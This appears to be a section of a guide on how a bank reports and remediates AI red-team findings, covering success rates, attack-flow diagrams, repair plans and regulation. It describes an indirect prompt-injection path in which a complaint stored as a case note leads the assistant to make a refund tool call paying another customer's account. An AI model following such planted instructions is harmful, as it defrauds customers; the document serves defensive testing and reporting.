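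A single overall success rate is also misleading. The bank's testers made 100 attempts at indirect injection, through case notes and help articles, and 16 succeeded. They also made 800 attempts to get fraudulent payments past the classifier, and 218 succeeded. The combined rate is 234 of 900, or 26 per cent, but it mostly reflects the classifier test, half of which assumed access that no ordinary customer has. If the testers had also sent the assistant 1,000 stored prompts that all failed, the overall rate would have dropped to 12 per cent without any improvement in security.

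Executives may misread a clean result even more easily. "No vulnerabilities found" sounds like a statement about the system, but it describes only what the testers tried. After the server fix, an honest version could be:

> On 24 November, refund server build 4.13 refused every request we sent to pay another customer's account. None of our 50 attempts through case notes opened a fraudulent ticket. We did not test instructions hidden in account records.

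The server's refusals are the strongest evidence here, since 50 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent. The executive can see from the last sentence where a problem may remain. None of this supports a claim that the assistant is secure.

### Showing the attack as a sequence

A diagram of the whole attack can help both engineers and executives because it shows how one step leads to the next, which a list of techniques doesn't. On 30 July, Cunningham and Robbins (*Attack Flow*, 2026) announced version 4 of MITRE's tool for drawing such diagrams. The tool now supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK and MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, so the bank could show the prompt injection and the resulting fraud in one diagram.

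For the refund attack, the flow would run from the complaint through the indexed case note, the other customer's question and the tool call to the pending ticket. The missing payee check would appear as a condition between the tool call and the ticket. An engineer could then see that a server rule blocks this path whatever the model does, while removing raw complaints from the document store closes only one entry point.

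Users can tag each step to show whether anyone detected it and whether the fix is needed, complete or validated. Investigators can view the full sequence, and a presentation view arranges the main steps for a briefing. Exported diagrams keep their TLP markings, which helps when an executive forwards one.

Two of the new features need care in a test report. One uses AI to draft a flow from a document, and Cunningham and Robbins tell users to check the draft against the source. The other suggests ATT&CK techniques that often occur together. These suggestions may help an investigator who has incomplete evidence of a real intrusion, but testers know what they did and should leave out any technique they didn't use. Because the source document describes an unfixed flaw, the bank may also prefer to run the tool on its own computers, which version 4 allows.

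The announcement includes no evidence that executives make better decisions with these diagrams. A diagram can also make an attack look more certain than it is, so the bank should write "10 of 50 attempts" beside the path.

### From the report to the repair

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming becomes a "performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the issues, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. They don't expect an organisation to address every risk. Their paper makes this argument without measuring how often companies act on reports, but the bank can use the steps to check its own progress. Six months after the report, it can count how many findings it has fixed and retested, how many it has formally accepted and how many have no owner.

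Under the more detailed procedure in AISI Japan's guide, the managers responsible for the system prepare an improvement plan, rank the measures by urgency and risk, and ask executives to approve it. The plan separates emergency, interim and permanent measures. For the refund flaw, the bank could switch off the refund tool the same day, turn it back on with a second employee checking every payee, and remove the extra check once the server rule passes its retest.

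The plan can include changes to how people work as well as to software. If the staff who approve refunds don't normally see the payee's name, the bank should add it to their screen even after fixing the server. The guide also recommends regular progress reviews at executive meetings, so that a fix doesn't stall after the first presentation. After the test, someone has to delete the testers' accounts and restore any defences the bank relaxed for them.

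### Readers outside the bank

Business customers may ask for proof of testing before they trust the bank with their data, but they rarely need the findings. A short letter can list the testing firm, the systems, the dates and the main exclusions, and state whether any serious findings remain open. It shouldn't describe an unfixed flaw or present a limited test as a general promise of security. If the bank discovers that someone has already exploited the flaw, it needs to tell the affected customers what happened to their accounts. That notice is separate from the letter and has its own legal deadlines.

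The public sometimes gets more detail. According to *Narratives Mislead*, Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software, publishes the agreed CVSS values with each disclosed report, so outsiders can check the rating. The bank's refund server is private, so publishing the finding would help fewer people, but the model's provider should receive any attack wording that might work on other systems.

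Auditors need evidence that the bank followed its own process. They may ask for the scope, the dated findings, the approvals and the retest results, and then check a few findings against the logs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a crosswalk that links its guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. It could help an auditor identify the control a finding concerns, but it doesn't show whether that control works.

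Regulators' demands depend on where the bank operates and what each system does. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their systems, and supervisors select some firms for advanced tests based on realistic threats. Those firms must give the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. The advanced tests must cover live production systems, so the bank's test on a copy would not qualify.

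The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep dated and signed test reports in their technical documentation. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's classifier probably falls outside it. A similar model that decided who gets a loan would probably be included.

New York's cybersecurity regulation requires many financial companies to run or commission penetration tests at least once a year and to fix vulnerabilities in order of risk. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations through testing, including red teaming. That defence concerns the uses of AI that the law prohibits, so it wouldn't excuse the bank for not fixing a refund flaw it knew about.

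None of these laws requires ATLAS labels, and a coverage percentage alone would not satisfy any of them. The dated record of what the bank knew and did is more useful. If the executives decide to leave the refund tool running during the three-day repair, the bank should record who accepted the risk, why, and how staff watched for fraudulent refunds.
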